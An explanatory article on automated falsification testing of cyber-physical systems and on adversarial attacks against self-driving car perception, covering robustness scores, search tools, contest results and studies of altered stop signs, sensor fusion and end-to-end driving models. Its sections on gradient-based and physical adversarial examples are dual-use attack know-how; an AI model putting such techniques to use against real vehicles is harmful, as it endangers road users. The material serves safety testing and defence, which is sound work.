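To automate the search for failures in a simulator, a tester needs a requirement that software can check and a measure of how close each run came to violating it. Researchers commonly write the requirement in signal temporal logic and use its robustness value as the measure. Falsification then means searching for an input that makes this value negative.

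### Turning a requirement into a number

Signal temporal logic, which Oded Maler and Dejan Nickovic introduced in 2004, describes how quantities may behave over time. Its simplest statements compare a quantity with a limit, such as "speed is at most 120". Longer statements combine these with words such as "and", "always" and "eventually", and each word about time applies over a specified time window. A few rules determine the robustness value.

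| Statement | Robustness value |
|---|---|
| Speed is at most 120 (at one moment) | 120 minus the speed |
| Not A | The value of A with its sign reversed |
| A and B | The smaller of the two values |
| A or B | The larger of the two values |
| Always A, within a window | The smallest value A takes in the window |
| Eventually A, within a window | The largest value A takes in the window |

Suppose the speed is 100, 115 and 110 at three successive moments. The margins below 120 are 20, 5 and 10, so "always at most 120" has the value 5, the smallest margin, and "eventually at most 120" has the value 20, the largest. "A until B" requires B to happen within the window and A to hold up to then. For each moment in the window, the software takes the smaller of B's value at that moment and A's lowest value so far, then keeps the largest of these results.

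The rules also work on nested statements. One requirement in the public benchmark Chasing Cars is that, at every moment in the first 70 seconds, the gap between the last two of five cars must reach at least 15 within the next 30 seconds. "Eventually" uses the widest gap in each 30-second stretch, and "always" uses the lowest value across all the stretches. If the gap never exceeds 13 during some stretch, the value is −2 or lower.

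Other definitions of robustness exist, but *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) describes this min/max form as the most common in testing. The paper treats a value of exactly 0 as inconclusive. The requirements "at most 120" and "below 120" both have the value 120 minus the speed, but a car travelling at exactly 120 satisfies only the first.

*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) uses a public benchmark in which a simulated car with an automatic transmission starts from rest. The inputs are the throttle and the brake, and the outputs are the speed, the engine speed and the gear. The speed must stay at or below 120 for the first 20 seconds. A computer can't try every possible pedal movement, so the paper represents the throttle by seven values and the brake by three, evenly spaced over 50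 seconds, with a smooth curve between them. This reduces the search to lists of ten numbers.

One such list holds the throttle fully open for the first three values and then closes it. The speed peaks at 119.6 within the window, so the run has a value of about +0.4. The car passes 120 shortly afterwards, but the requirement doesn't cover that period. With the throttle fully open throughout, the speed reaches 120.2 at 20 seconds, so the value is about −0.2 and the tester has a counterexample.

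### Why a simple downhill search gets stuck

The min and max rules often prevent the value from falling smoothly towards the nearest failure, so the tester can't just keep moving downhill. As the input changes, the worst moment of a run may jump from second 5 to second 18, which changes the slope abruptly. There may also be several valleys, most with a lowest point above zero. The simulator adds switches, such as gear changes, and usually supplies no gradient.

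Some requirements produce plateaus in the value that guides the search. For example, one transmission requirement is that a car that shifts into first gear must stay there for 2.5 seconds. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues found that the value for this requirement stuck at fixed levels such as 0.5 because gears are whole numbers. Most small changes to the pedals don't change the value, so the search can't tell which direction to try.

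Requirements that mix units cause the scale problem. Another transmission requirement is that if the engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute for 30 seconds (A), the vehicle's speed must stay below 35 for the first 4 seconds (B). In logic, "if A then B" means "not A, or B", so its value is the larger of minus A and B. Suppose the engine peaks at 3,500 and the early speed at 33. A then has the value −500 and B has 2, so the whole statement has the value 500. Raising the early speed to 36 breaks B, but the value stays at 500 because the engine term is still larger. The vehicle's speed affects the value only once the engine's peak is low enough. If the engine peaks at 2,900, for example, the same early speed of 36 gives −1, a counterexample.

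### Ways of searching

Uniform random search samples inputs with equal probability from the permitted range and does not use the results of earlier runs. It is the baseline that more sophisticated methods should outperform.

Simulated annealing starts from one input, tries nearby ones and keeps improvements. It also accepts some worse inputs, often at first and rarely later, so that it doesn't get stuck at an input that is better than its neighbors but not the best overall. The tool ATheNA combines this search with hints that engineers write by hand, such as "keep the throttle high", and weighs these against the robustness value. ForeSee, built to solve the scale problem, chooses one part of the requirement at a time, scores only that part numerically and treats the other parts as true or false.

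Bayesian optimisation suits slow simulations. After a few runs, it fits a statistical model that predicts the value of every untried input and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. It then simulates the input that looks most worthwhile, either because its predicted value is low or because the prediction is uncertain, and refits the model.

Other tools replace the simulator with a fast approximation, called a surrogate. ARIsTEO does this for models that need hours for a single simulation. It fits a surrogate, searches it for failures and checks each one on the original model. If the failure doesn't occur there, ARIsTEO uses the run to improve the surrogate. FlexiFal does much the same, with a neural network or a decision tree as the surrogate.

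FReaK searches its surrogate more systematically, by making it linear. Consider a toy system in which *x* shrinks to 0.9*x* at each step and *y* becomes 0.5*y* + *x*². The *x*² term makes the system nonlinear. If a third variable *z* stands for *x*², then *z* shrinks to 0.81*z* and *y* becomes 0.5*y* + *z*, so the system in *x*, *y* and *z* is linear. Real systems rarely become exactly linear, but enough extra variables often give a good approximation, called a Koopman model. FReaK fits one to simulation data and computes its reachable set, which is all the states the model can reach under the permitted inputs. An optimiser then finds the path in that set with the lowest robustness value, using yes-or-no variables for choices such as which moment is the worst. FReaK simulates the original system with the input that produces this path and, if the requirement still holds, refits the model.

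Automata learning approximates the system with a finite-state machine. FalCAuN allows only a few levels of throttle and brake, advances in fixed time steps, and queries the simulator to learn a machine that reproduces the observed behaviour. A model checker, a program that examines every path through such a machine, then looks for a violation. The same machine can be used to check several requirements. However, it doesn't capture what happens between time steps, so some of its counterexamples don't hold up under a finer check.

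### What the 2025 contest found

ARCH-COMP, a yearly friendly competition for tools that test and verify such systems, compares these methods on shared benchmarks. Under the rules in *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025), each team runs its tool ten times on each requirement, because most methods involve chance, with a limit of 1,500 simulations per run. The teams use their own computers and submit the inputs they found, which an organiser reruns to confirm the violations. In one part of the contest the teams choose the shape of the inputs, such as smooth curves, and in the other they must use steps at fixed intervals.

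The table compares random search with the best guided tool on some requirements in the part with free input shapes. The best tool is the one with the most successful runs, and ties are broken by the lowest average number of simulations.

| Requirement | Random search | Best guided tool |
|---|---|---|
| Speed at most 120 for 20 s | 0 of 10 runs | FReaK: 10 of 10, mean 4.8 simulations |
| Engine speed below 4,750 for 10 s | 10 of 10, mean 7.6 | FReaK: 10 of 10, mean 2.1 |
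| Stay in first gear for 2.5 s after entering it | 1 of 10, after 923 | FReaK: 10 of 10, mean 8.7 |
| Chasing Cars, hardest gap requirement (CC4) | 0 of 10 runs | FReaK: 10 of 10, mean 176.7 |
| Chasing Cars, another gap requirement (CC5) | 10 of 10, mean 28.5 | ARIsTEO: 10 of 10, mean 31.4 |
| Neural controller of a magnet, 3% tolerance | 10 of 10, mean 38.6 | FReaK: 10 of 10, mean 2.0 |
| The same controller, 4% tolerance | Not run | FReaK: 10 of 10, mean 30.9 |
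| Steam condenser with neural controller | Not run | FReaK: 10 of 10, mean 45.1 |

Random search was the baseline, but it broke 16 of the 18 requirements on which the contest has results for it, 12 of them in every run, and on CC5 it needed fewer simulations than any guided tool. Many of the benchmarks are therefore easy, and beating random search on them is weak evidence that a new method is good. The speed limit of 120 is harder to break. Even a fully open throttle exceeds it by only 0.2, so almost any other input stays below it, and ten randomly drawn numbers hardly ever land close enough to the right corner of the input space. ARIsTEO and ATheNA also failed in all ten runs, although ATheNA had a handwritten hint to keep the throttle high and the brake low.

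FReaK found a counterexample in every run on all 21 requirements for which it had results, which is the strongest evidence in the contest for combining surrogates with reachability. However, the contest counts only simulations of the original system, not the computing time for fitting the surrogate and solving the optimisation problem. That time could matter more than the simulations when each one takes a second.

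The averages cover only successful runs, so they also need careful reading. ForeSee broke the speed requirement in five of ten runs, taking about 406 simulations on average in those five. If each failed run used its full 1,500 simulations, the average across all ten runs was about 950. Another tool, Ψ-TaLiRo, used a version of Bayesian optimisation that had to share 1,500 simulations among all of a model's requirements, which puts it at a disadvantage in a row-by-row comparison. Khandait and colleagues declared no winner, partly because some tools need laborious tuning for each problem.

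The benchmarks with neural controllers are the closest the contest comes to systems with learned components. In one, a neural network keeps a levitating magnet at a requested position. Whenever the magnet strays beyond its tolerance, it must return to within tolerance in two seconds or less and stay there for one second. Raising the main part of the tolerance from 3% to 4% of the requested position made failures much harder to find. FReaK needed about 31 simulations on average instead of 2, and the Bayesian tool went from finding a failure in every run to finding none. A tester using only the Bayesian tool would have seen an obviously faulty controller appear sound after this small change in the requirement.

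The steam condenser's controller is a recurrent neural network, which carries information from one time step to the next. It must hold the pressure between 87 and 87.5 during the last five seconds of a run. Only FReaK found an input that violated this requirement. The 2025 contest also added five artificial models built from recurrent networks, and no tool found a violation for the one called SB2.

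### When a camera is part of the loop

None of these methods works directly on camera input, because there are 256 to the power of 1.8 million possible colour images of 1,000 by 600 pixels. Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, avoided searching all of these images by analysing the perception network and the rest of the system separately and using each analysis to narrow the other. To their knowledge, theirs was the first method to falsify temporal-logic requirements of whole closed-loop systems with learned components.

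The main example is a simulated car with automatic emergency braking that approaches a stationary vehicle. Radar measures distances up to 30 metres. Beyond that, the system depends on a camera and an image classifier to detect the vehicle. The car's distance to the vehicle must always stay above zero.

1. A logic-based falsifier simulates the car with an imaginary classifier that is always right. It sorts the starting speeds and distances into safe and unsafe. The unsafe ones lead to a crash even with perfect vision.
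2. It does the same with an imaginary classifier that is always wrong.
3. The starting points that are safe with perfect vision and unsafe with useless vision form the region of uncertainty. There, a mistake by the classifier can decide the outcome.
4. A second program studies the real classifier alone, on pictures that match this region, and looks for misclassifications.
5. The falsifier simulates the complete system on the misclassified cases. If the car crashes, the tester has a counterexample for the whole system. If not, the method revises the region and repeats the search.

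In the fourth step, the program places a car in a road scene and varies the car's sideways position, its distance and the brightness of the picture, rather than changing individual pixels. Each picture therefore corresponds to a point in a cube. The program spreads sample points evenly through the cube, runs the classifier on each picture and interpolates between the answers to map where the classifier fails. The researchers tested two public image classifiers, AlexNet and Inception-v3, on 1,000 pictures each. On 300 new pictures, the maps disagreed with AlexNet in about 9% of cases and with Inception-v3 in about 17%. The maps are only rough guides to where to test, but that is enough because the final simulation uses the real classifier.

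With AlexNet in the loop, some misclassified pictures led to crashes and others did not. A car starting at 25 miles per hour and 40 metres away crashed, with a value of −24.6, as did one starting at 31 miles per hour and 56 metres away, with a value of −24.4. AlexNet also missed the vehicle when the car started at 28 miles per hour and 50 metres away, but the car stopped in time, with a value of +9.9. A car starting at 24 miles per hour and 35 metres away also stopped in time. To check that the classifier had caused the crashes, the researchers moved the stationary vehicle sideways to a position where the classifier should recognise it. For the car starting at 31 miles per hour and 56 metres away, this raised the value from −24.4 to +12.4.

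Inception-v3 made an isolated mistake on a car about 5 metres away, but this had no effect because the braking system relies on radar at that distance. A tester who looked only at the classifiers would have listed this error with those that caused crashes. A defender with limited time can use the region of uncertainty to decide which errors of a perception model to fix first.

In a second study, the team trained a small network to recognise cows in a driving simulator and connected it to the brakes. The network reached 95% accuracy on pictures held back from training. The team found a cluster of misclassified pictures and an isolated one elsewhere. It simulated misclassified pictures directly, without using imaginary classifiers, and most of those it simulated led to a collision. The high average accuracy was therefore a poor guide to performance in the cases that mattered.

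The method treats an always-wrong classifier as the worst case, but one that alternates between right and wrong answers might do more harm in some systems. A car that brakes for an obstacle, stops detecting it and accelerates again could crash from a starting point that the first two steps had marked as safe. This seems unlikely for a simple braking system, but a controller with more complicated reactions would need a broader definition of the region.

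### What has followed since 2017

Neural controllers are now part of the standard benchmarks. The steam condenser comes from a 2019 paper by Shakiba Yaghoubi and Georgios Fainekos on testing control systems with learned components, and the artificial recurrent models were added in 2025. But none of the contest's models has a camera or any other learned perception, so the contest doesn't measure progress on the problem that Dreossi and colleagues addressed. They acknowledged that their own work left out the fusion of several sensors found in real vehicles, and that the analysis would have to handle streams of images on a far larger scale.

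Surrogates have spread steadily in the contest, with ARIsTEO joining in 2020, FlexiFal in 2023 and FReaK in 2024. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) covers the newest edition, which added CRLFal, a tool based on reinforcement learning. Ordinary robustness gives an agent one score for a whole run, which makes it hard to tell which actions helped. CRLFal computes a reward at each step from how much the behaviour so far has contributed to a violation. With step-shaped inputs and a limit of 100 simulations, it found violations of every transmission requirement in all ten runs, and it needed about 31 simulations on average for the speed limit. FReaK averaged 4.5 simulations for the speed limit with step-shaped inputs in 2025, but it didn't take part in 2026, so the two tools have no direct comparison that year. Tools that use language models to propose inputs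 have also appeared.

### What a search that finds nothing proves

Simulation can show that a requirement fails by producing an example, but it can't show that a requirement holds for systems this complex. Random search made 15,000 attempts to break the speed limit and found no violations. If a share *p* of all inputs caused a violation, the chance of missing it every time would be (1 − *p*) to the power of 15,000, which falls below 5% once *p* exceeds 0.02%. The tester can be fairly confident that fewer than 1 in 5,000 randomly drawn inputs break the limit. This estimate applies to accidents only if drivers press the pedals at random.

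Part-X, an option in Ψ-TaLiRo, divides the inputs into regions and estimates what share of inputs fail, with a 95% confidence interval. For the first-gear requirement with smooth inputs, it found no violation and gave an interval of 0 to 0, yet FReaK found a violation in every run. The same happened with the Chasing Cars requirement CC4 and the steam condenser. On another Chasing Cars requirement, Part-X reported 0 to 0 even though it had found counterexamples itself in nine runs out of ten. Khandait and colleagues publish these figures without analysing them in depth. The likely explanation is that Part-X computes the interval from a statistical model fitted to the sampled points. That model can miss a very narrow region of failures, which would make the interval wrong.

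A failed search is also evidence only about the input shapes it tried. With smooth pedal movements, Part-X found no way to break the first-gear requirement. With abrupt steps, it found a violation in every run, after about 13 simulations on average, and estimated that between 22% and 59% of inputs fail. A tester who assumed smooth movements because human feet move smoothly would have missed these failures, but someone who manipulates the pedal signal electronically wouldn't be limited to smooth movements.

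Results also depend on which tools take part. In the 2026 contest, no tool broke the steam condenser's requirement, although FReaK had done so in all ten runs on the same benchmark a year earlier. No tool broke SB2 in either year, and it is unclear from the results whether it is safe or just hard to break.

### From the simulator to the road

A counterexample shows that the system fails in the simulator, and a check on another computer may not confirm even that. In the contest, the organisers' checking software failed to confirm some violations because its configuration differed from the one the team had used to find them. In another case, an input just below the permitted limit of 61.2 became exactly 61.2 when the team exported it with fewer decimal places, and the checker rejected it as illegal.

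The size of the robustness value gives some idea of which counterexamples would also make the real system fail. Full throttle breaks the speed limit by 0.2, so if the simulator overstated the car's speed by 0.2%, the real car would obey the limit. The crashes in the braking study have values near −24, so a small error in the vehicle model is unlikely to turn them into safe stops. That study's perception results are less certain because the researchers made the pictures by placing a car in a road scene, linked the simulated distance to the picture by hand, and used a single picture for each counterexample. A classifier may react differently to photographs, and a real camera would deliver a new picture many times a second as the car approached.

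Failures that a simulator misses are harder to notice than failures it wrongly predicts. A simulator can't show a failure caused by something its makers left out, such as a worn brake or a radar reflection from a wet road. A tester can check simulated crashes on a test track, starting with those that have the largest margins. Only tests on physical hardware can reveal the failures the simulator misses, and the tester has no list of them to work from.

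## Do inputs that fool a vehicle's perception model change how the vehicle drives?

Inputs that fool a vehicle's perception model often don't change how the vehicle drives. In the automatic-braking study by Dreossi and colleagues, some misclassified images led to simulated crashes, while in other cases the car still stopped in time. Researchers who deliberately attack vehicle perception have found the same split, though most of them measured only how often the model was wrong, not how its errors affected braking and steering.

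### Finding an adversarial example

A picture-recognition model turns pixel values into a score for each possible answer. An attacker who has the model can compute the gradient of the right answer's score, with one slope per pixel, and move every pixel a little in the direction that lowers the score:

*x*′ = *x* − *ε* · sign(*g*)

Here *x* is the picture, *g* is the gradient, and *ε* is the largest change allowed to any pixel. The sign function keeps only the plus or minus sign of each component of *g*. This single step is the fast gradient sign method. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps, recomputes the gradient after each one, and brings any pixel that has changed by more than *ε* back within that limit.

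A toy model shows why tiny changes to an image can be enough to fool a perception model. Suppose the toy model multiplies each of 100,000 pixel values by a weight of +0.001 or −0.001, adds up the results and detects a stop sign if the sum is above zero. If the sum for a picture is 30, changing every pixel by one step on the 0–255 brightness scale, always in the direction that lowers the sum, reduces it by 100, and the model no longer detects the sign. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the sum by about 0.3.

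An attacker who can only submit images and read the model's scores has to estimate the gradient. The attacker shifts the image slightly in a random direction, then equally far in the opposite direction, and compares the two scores. Each comparison estimates the slope in only one direction, so the attack needs many queries. Attackers can rarely read the scores of a car on the road, so most attacks on commercial vehicles use a public surrogate model and rely on the altered input also fooling the vehicle's unknown model.

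An altered physical object must also fool the model as its appearance in the camera image changes. As a car drives from 45 metres to 5 metres away from a sign, the sign becomes nine times as wide in the image. The angle and the light change too, and motion blurs the image. The attacker therefore looks for an alteration that lowers the score on average over many simulated distances, angles and lighting conditions. An alteration that works well on average can still fail at some of the distances the car passes through.

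### From the laboratory to one commercial car

Opinion about the danger has shifted back and forth. *SoK: On the Semantic AI Security in Autonomous Driving* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022) recounts that researchers wrote in 2017 that there was "no need to worry" about adversarial examples in vehicle object detection. Two papers in 2018 countered this claim with physical demonstrations.

*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known work from this period. It describes a method for finding alterations to road signs that still fool a classifier when the viewpoint and other conditions change. The altered signs often made standard sign classifiers give the wrong answer the researchers had chosen. No standard test existed, so the researchers proposed one with a laboratory stage and a field stage. They measured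 the classifiers' answers, and no car acted on them.

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system. The researchers didn't have access to the system's internals, and they write that their signs fooled the car consistently in real driving conditions. The attack was on a single car, though, and for several years nobody knew whether other car models would react the same way.

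### Following the error to the brakes

Shen and colleagues reviewed 53 papers from 2017 to 2021 on the security of learned components in self-driving cars. Only 16 of the 63 attacks and defences in these papers (25.4%) had a system-level test, in which a complete driving system controlled a real or simulated car. For camera object detection, the most studied component, the share was 7.4%. In comparable research on drones, every attack paper tested a whole system. One likely reason for the gap is that a suitable test vehicle costs about $250,000.

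Shen and colleagues tested three published stop-sign attacks on a simulated car with a detector, a tracker, a planner and a controller. They tried 45 combinations of speed (10 to 30 miles per hour), weather and light. The attacks fooled the detector about as well as originally reported, and one made it miss the sign in over 90% of pictures taken within ten metres. But two never made the car cross the stop line, and the third did so only at 10 miles per hour.

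The outcome depended on whether the tracker kept the sign on its list. The detector had usually found the sign from further away, and the tracker kept it listed while the detector missed it close up. At 10 miles per hour, however, the car takes three times as long to cover the last ten metres as it does at 30, so the detector missed the sign in enough pictures in a row for the tracker to delete it. The car would have seemed safe in tests run only at higher speeds.

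To check the simulator, Shen and colleagues compared its detection results with those from 20 drives past a physical sign. The average correlation was 0.75, which they consider sufficient. This supports the realism of the simulated camera, but it doesn't test whether the simulated car brakes like a real one.

In simulations by Wang, Luo and colleagues, none of the previously published attacks they tested made the car run a stop sign. They also recorded road video at different distances and measured how often each detector found the sign. Their results for one older detector show that an average can be misleading.

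| Distance to the sign | Unaltered sign detected | Altered sign detected |
|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 100% | 58.2% |
| 5–10 m | 100% | 90.0% |
| 10–15 m | 71.3% | 76.2% |
| 15–20 m | 31.3% | 34.6% |
| 20–25 m | 0% | 0.1% |
| 25–45 m | 0% | 0% |

The paper gives this attack a success rate of 71%, which is the average miss rate over the nine stretches of road measured. By the same calculation, the detector missed the unaltered sign about 66% of the time, because it detects nothing beyond 20 metres. Between 10 and 20 metres, it detected the altered sign slightly more often than the unaltered one. The alteration clearly worked only in the last 10 metres.

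Another attack, on a better detector, failed at the distances that mattered most. A car travelling at 30 miles per hour needs about 15 metres to stop, and the detector still found the altered sign in 90.4% of pictures taken 15 to 20 metres from it. The car crosses that stretch in just under 0.4 seconds, so a camera taking 20 pictures a second would deliver about seven, and the detector would find the sign in six or seven of them.

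Wang, Luo and colleagues blame the design of the attacks, which ignored braking distance and how the sign's size changes as the car approaches. When they accounted for both, the car ran the sign far more often. The tracker therefore protects against attackers who consider only the detector, but a defender can't assume that all attackers will do the same.

### Four cars on sale

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four popular car models from 2023 and 2024 that recognise stop signs, speed-limit signs or both. They reproduced three published attacks that aim to hide a sign, using two public surrogate detectors to derive the altered signs. They tested each of the 30 resulting combinations of car, sign, attack and surrogate three times, at 5 miles per hour on the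 empty roof of a car park in sunny weather.

The car recognised the sign every time in 28 of the 30 combinations, and the attack worked every time in the other two. The overall success rate was 6.67%, whereas the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for transfer between models.

Both successful attacks were on the stop-sign recognition of the same car, which read speed limits correctly under all the attacks. The original papers reported transfer rates below 20% for one of these two attacks and below 50% for the other. The attack with the highest published transfer rate, 89.8%, failed on all four cars, even though it had fooled an unnamed commercial car in its original paper. Published success rates therefore poorly predicted which attacks would work on which car. The 2019 result is consistent with this, since an attack can work reliably on one car and fail on another.

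Wang, Xie and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That seems generous, because it counts all the sales of five brands, while the team tested one model from each of four. Three runs are also few, since an attack that works 63% of the time would fail all three about one time in twenty.

The tests also did not measure any effect on driving. A person drove each car, and the researchers judged success by whether the car displayed the sign when the driver needed it. A missed sign matters less when the driver can see it than when software has to stop the car.

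### Why hiding a sign is harder than faking one

While investigating the low success rate, the team found that many commercial cars store the locations of signs they detect. They showed a car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for 20 to 60 seconds and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. A typical tracker drops an object after about three seconds, but these cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed its location. Such a memory would also have prevented the failure at 10 miles per hour in Shen and colleagues' simulation.

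The team calls this memory one potential major factor in the low success rate, but its results suggest that other factors also mattered. The car without such a memory resisted all six stop-sign attacks, and the car that was vulnerable to two of them had such a memory. The commercial models may differ too much from the public surrogates for the attacks to transfer, but four cars are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

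Memory has opposite effects on two kinds of attack. Suppose a sign stays in view long enough for the car to have five chances to store it, and an attack fools the detector in each with a probability of 50%. To hide a real sign, the attacker has to succeed all five times, and the chance of that is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. To make the car store a false sign, he needs to succeed only once, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. In general, if *f*₁ to *f*ₘ are the success rates at each of *m* chances, then

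- hiding succeeds with probability *f*₁ · *f*₂ · … · *f*ₘ
- faking succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *f*₁)(1 − *f*₂) … (1 − *f*ₘ)

and Wang, Xie and colleagues prove that faking is never the harder of the two when the individual rates are equal.

When reassessed with these formulas, the three published hiding attacks dropped from average success rates of 47.5%, 56.8% and 87.1% to estimated system-level rates of 5.2%, 6.6% and 45.1%, even for attackers with full knowledge of the detector. For the paper that proposed both a hiding and a faking attack, the estimates with transfer to unknown models are 12.4% for hiding and 64.2% for faking.

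These estimates multiply the chances as if they were independent, but real misses cluster, so hiding a sign is probably somewhat easier than the formula suggests, and faking one somewhat harder. The team tested only hiding attacks on the four cars, so the high success rates for faking come only from calculation. Still, a manufacturer that adds memory to protect against missed signs has good reason to require more evidence before the car stores a sign. A map of sign locations can supply some of that evidence, but not for a temporary sign at roadworks until someone updates the map.

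### More sensors and more cars

Many vehicles combine cameras with radar or lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances. This sensor fusion can happen early, by merging internal features computed from each sensor's data, or late, by combining the separate results from each sensor. If the camera misses a car ahead, the radar may still detect it, and a disagreement between the two can reveal a fault or an attack.

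The protection depends on the errors being independent. Khan and Hasan (2026), in *Cross-Modal Phantom*, inserted matching false objects into the camera and lidar data of 400 recorded road scenes, and a modern fusion model accepted the false object in 85.5% of cases. The grid attacks described earlier also pass the residual test because their false readings agree with one another. But Khan and Hasan simulated the effect on the data without interfering with any sensor, and they did not include a tracker or planner. Their result is therefore little evidence of whether somebody could keep the false camera and lidar objects aligned in front of a moving car, or whether the car would brake.

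According to the 2025 review *SoK*, objects close to the vehicle, which call for immediate action, are harder to fake because they produce more detailed laser scans. Sensor fusion has a separate weakness, since it has to match data from the same instant. If a car approaches an obstacle at 15 metres per second and one sensor's data arrives 0.1 seconds late, the two sensors place the obstacle 1.5 metres apart. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), a Virginia Tech dissertation, describes how delays too small to notice degrade perception, and proposes checking whether the sensors' data stay consistent over time. Testing each sensor's model separately would not reveal this failure, because every model works correctly.

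Research on combining cameras with radar is newer. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) claims to be the first systematic test, with eight camera attacks and three radar attacks against five fusion algorithms. It measured object detection and distance estimates, so whether these attacks change how a vehicle drives remains an open question.

Some research studies attacks on vehicles that share what they perceive. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) examined a car that sends slightly false positions to a neighbouring car, first on recorded trips and then in a closed-loop simulator. In one series, a stopped vehicle partly blocked the lane, and the false data made it appear to stand clear. The neighbouring car braked late in four of ten cases. In the worst case, the car was still moving at 22 kilometres per hour with 0.1 seconds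 left before impact. The researchers' own defence detected the attack in all 22 closed-loop runs, whether or not the attack succeeded, but with so few runs the true detection rate could still be as low as about 87%.

*Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (2026) simulated traffic in which vehicles respond to one another's radio messages. False messages about speed and motion raised the number of collisions from 66 to 105. Flooding the network with messages produced by far the most transmissions, over 234,000, but only 65 collisions. A combined attack left the total at 66, but seven of those collisions were associated with the attack. An unchanged total doesn't prove that an attack had no effect, because traffic that reacts to it can avoid some accidents and have others.

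### Driving models without separate parts

In cars built from separate modules, trackers and planners compensate for perception errors. End-to-end driving models instead learn to turn sensor data directly into a path or into steering and braking, so an engineer has no list of tracked objects to inspect.

*AD²* tested two driving agents, Transfuser and Interfuser, on a busy 1,130-metre route in the CARLA simulator. The researchers distorted the camera images with blur, coloured strips or false objects, but left the other sensors alone. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each offence, such as 0.6 for hitting another vehicle, so an agent that completes the route with two such collisions scores 36.

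Without any attack, Transfuser scored 100 and Interfuser 74. Blurring every picture reduced their scores to 0.1 and 1.5. Blurring only one picture in eleven, or about two pictures a second, reduced them to 36 and 70. Interfuser's score may have dropped less because its safety controller overrides predicted actions that break safety rules. This caution also made Interfuser drive so slowly and stop so often that, even without an attack, it ran out of time after 74% of the route.

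The results for the other distortions are erratic. With the strongest coloured strips, Transfuser scored 0.3 when they appeared in every picture, 100 in every fourth and 22 in every eleventh. Interfuser sometimes scored higher under attack than without one. The researchers suggest the effect depends on whether the distortion happens to cover something important. On a single route, chance could produce much of this variation. The collapse under continuous blur is too large to be chance, but the ranking of the milder attacks isn't reliable. Human observers would also notice heavy blur.

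Because the blur is visible, it might confuse a driving model simply by making the picture unusual, rather than because it was carefully derived. *Off the Rails* (2026) included a control for this in its attacks on four planners, which generate several candidate paths and score them to choose one. A patch optimised to cause collisions raised the collision rate of two planners from 16.7% to 33.3% and that of another from 8.3% to 25.0%. A patch with a random texture left all the collision rates unchanged, just as random noise hardly moved the toy model's score.

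These figures come from a single driving log and are all multiples of one-twelfth, so each rise may reflect only two more collisions in twelve test cases. The study's measure of attack success counted the random patch as 100% successful against one planner, although that planner collided no more often than before. A defender who relied on that measure would have found a weakness that made no difference to safety. In another of the study's comparisons, one planner came dangerously close to a collision in 22.8% of situations, up from 4.9%. The planner trained on more varied images resisted the physical patch best but remained highly vulnerable to small changes across the whole image.

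*ReasonBreak* points out that corrupted text may affect a vision-language-action model's stated reasoning, its driving path or both. Engineers therefore can't treat the stated reasoning as independent evidence of whether the car is behaving sensibly.

These models are difficult to compare because some output words, such as "slow down", and others output a path. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026) tests several camera-only models on the same closed-loop driving task and compares the meaning of their outputs. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) examines whether an attack derived on one architecture works on another, which matters because manufacturers don't publish their models. A survey, *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025), lists how to test safety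 faithfully among the field's unsolved problems.

### Does the rest of the car protect or expose it?

The stop-sign experiments suggest that a vehicle's other components make it much safer than tests of its detector imply. Shen and colleagues cite an estimate that even an attack that fools a detector 98% of the time may not mislead the tracker. In *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, a review of 237 papers, however, Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri argue that a weakness in perception rarely stays isolated, because planning and control act on its outputs with little human oversight. They add that fusion and path planning can amplify the error.

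Their argument is too general for stop signs, where several experiments have found that errors stay isolated. It fits better where the car reacts to every picture. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* cites work in which an attack on automated lane centring made a car leave its lane before a driver could have reacted. A lane-centring system steers continuously, so each wrong picture can push the car further off course, and the car has no stored sign to fall back on. The argument also fits a false object that triggers braking after one detection. The rest of the car therefore gives more protection when the harmful action needs a long run of errors than when it needs only a few. An attacker with an attack policy can also choose which errors to cause at each moment, as the next section explains.

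Tests of single models can also miss failures, because a planner may make a dangerous decision even when perception is perfect. *Driving in Corner Case* (2025) provides an example.

Researchers ran two end-to-end driving models, UniAD and VAD, in closed loop over 500 real driving segments and added vehicles that cut in, merged abruptly or braked hard in front of the vehicle being driven. Both models scored notably worse than in steady traffic, although the researchers had not altered any images.

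Testers search for such situations automatically by fuzzing. A fuzzer randomly changes a driving scenario, for example by having a pedestrian step out earlier, runs it in a simulator, and keeps the scenarios that came closest to an accident as starting points for further changes. Fuzzing resembles the falsification tools described earlier, but it varies whole traffic scenes. Choi and colleagues name AV-Fuzzer (2020) and DriveFuzz (2022) as examples that exposed violations in autonomous driving systems, and note that later work has extended the search to the planning layer.

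Fuzzing can test how a car predicts other vehicles' movements and plans its own path, which none of the attacks in Shen and colleagues' review targeted. As with other safety testing, though, an attacker may be unable to cause the scenarios that fuzzing finds. *MetAdv* (2025) offers 23 digital and 10 physical attacks on one platform and passes the simulator's control commands to real vehicles, so a tester can repeat a simulated failure on a physical car.

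## How are failures of single components combined into a failure of the system?

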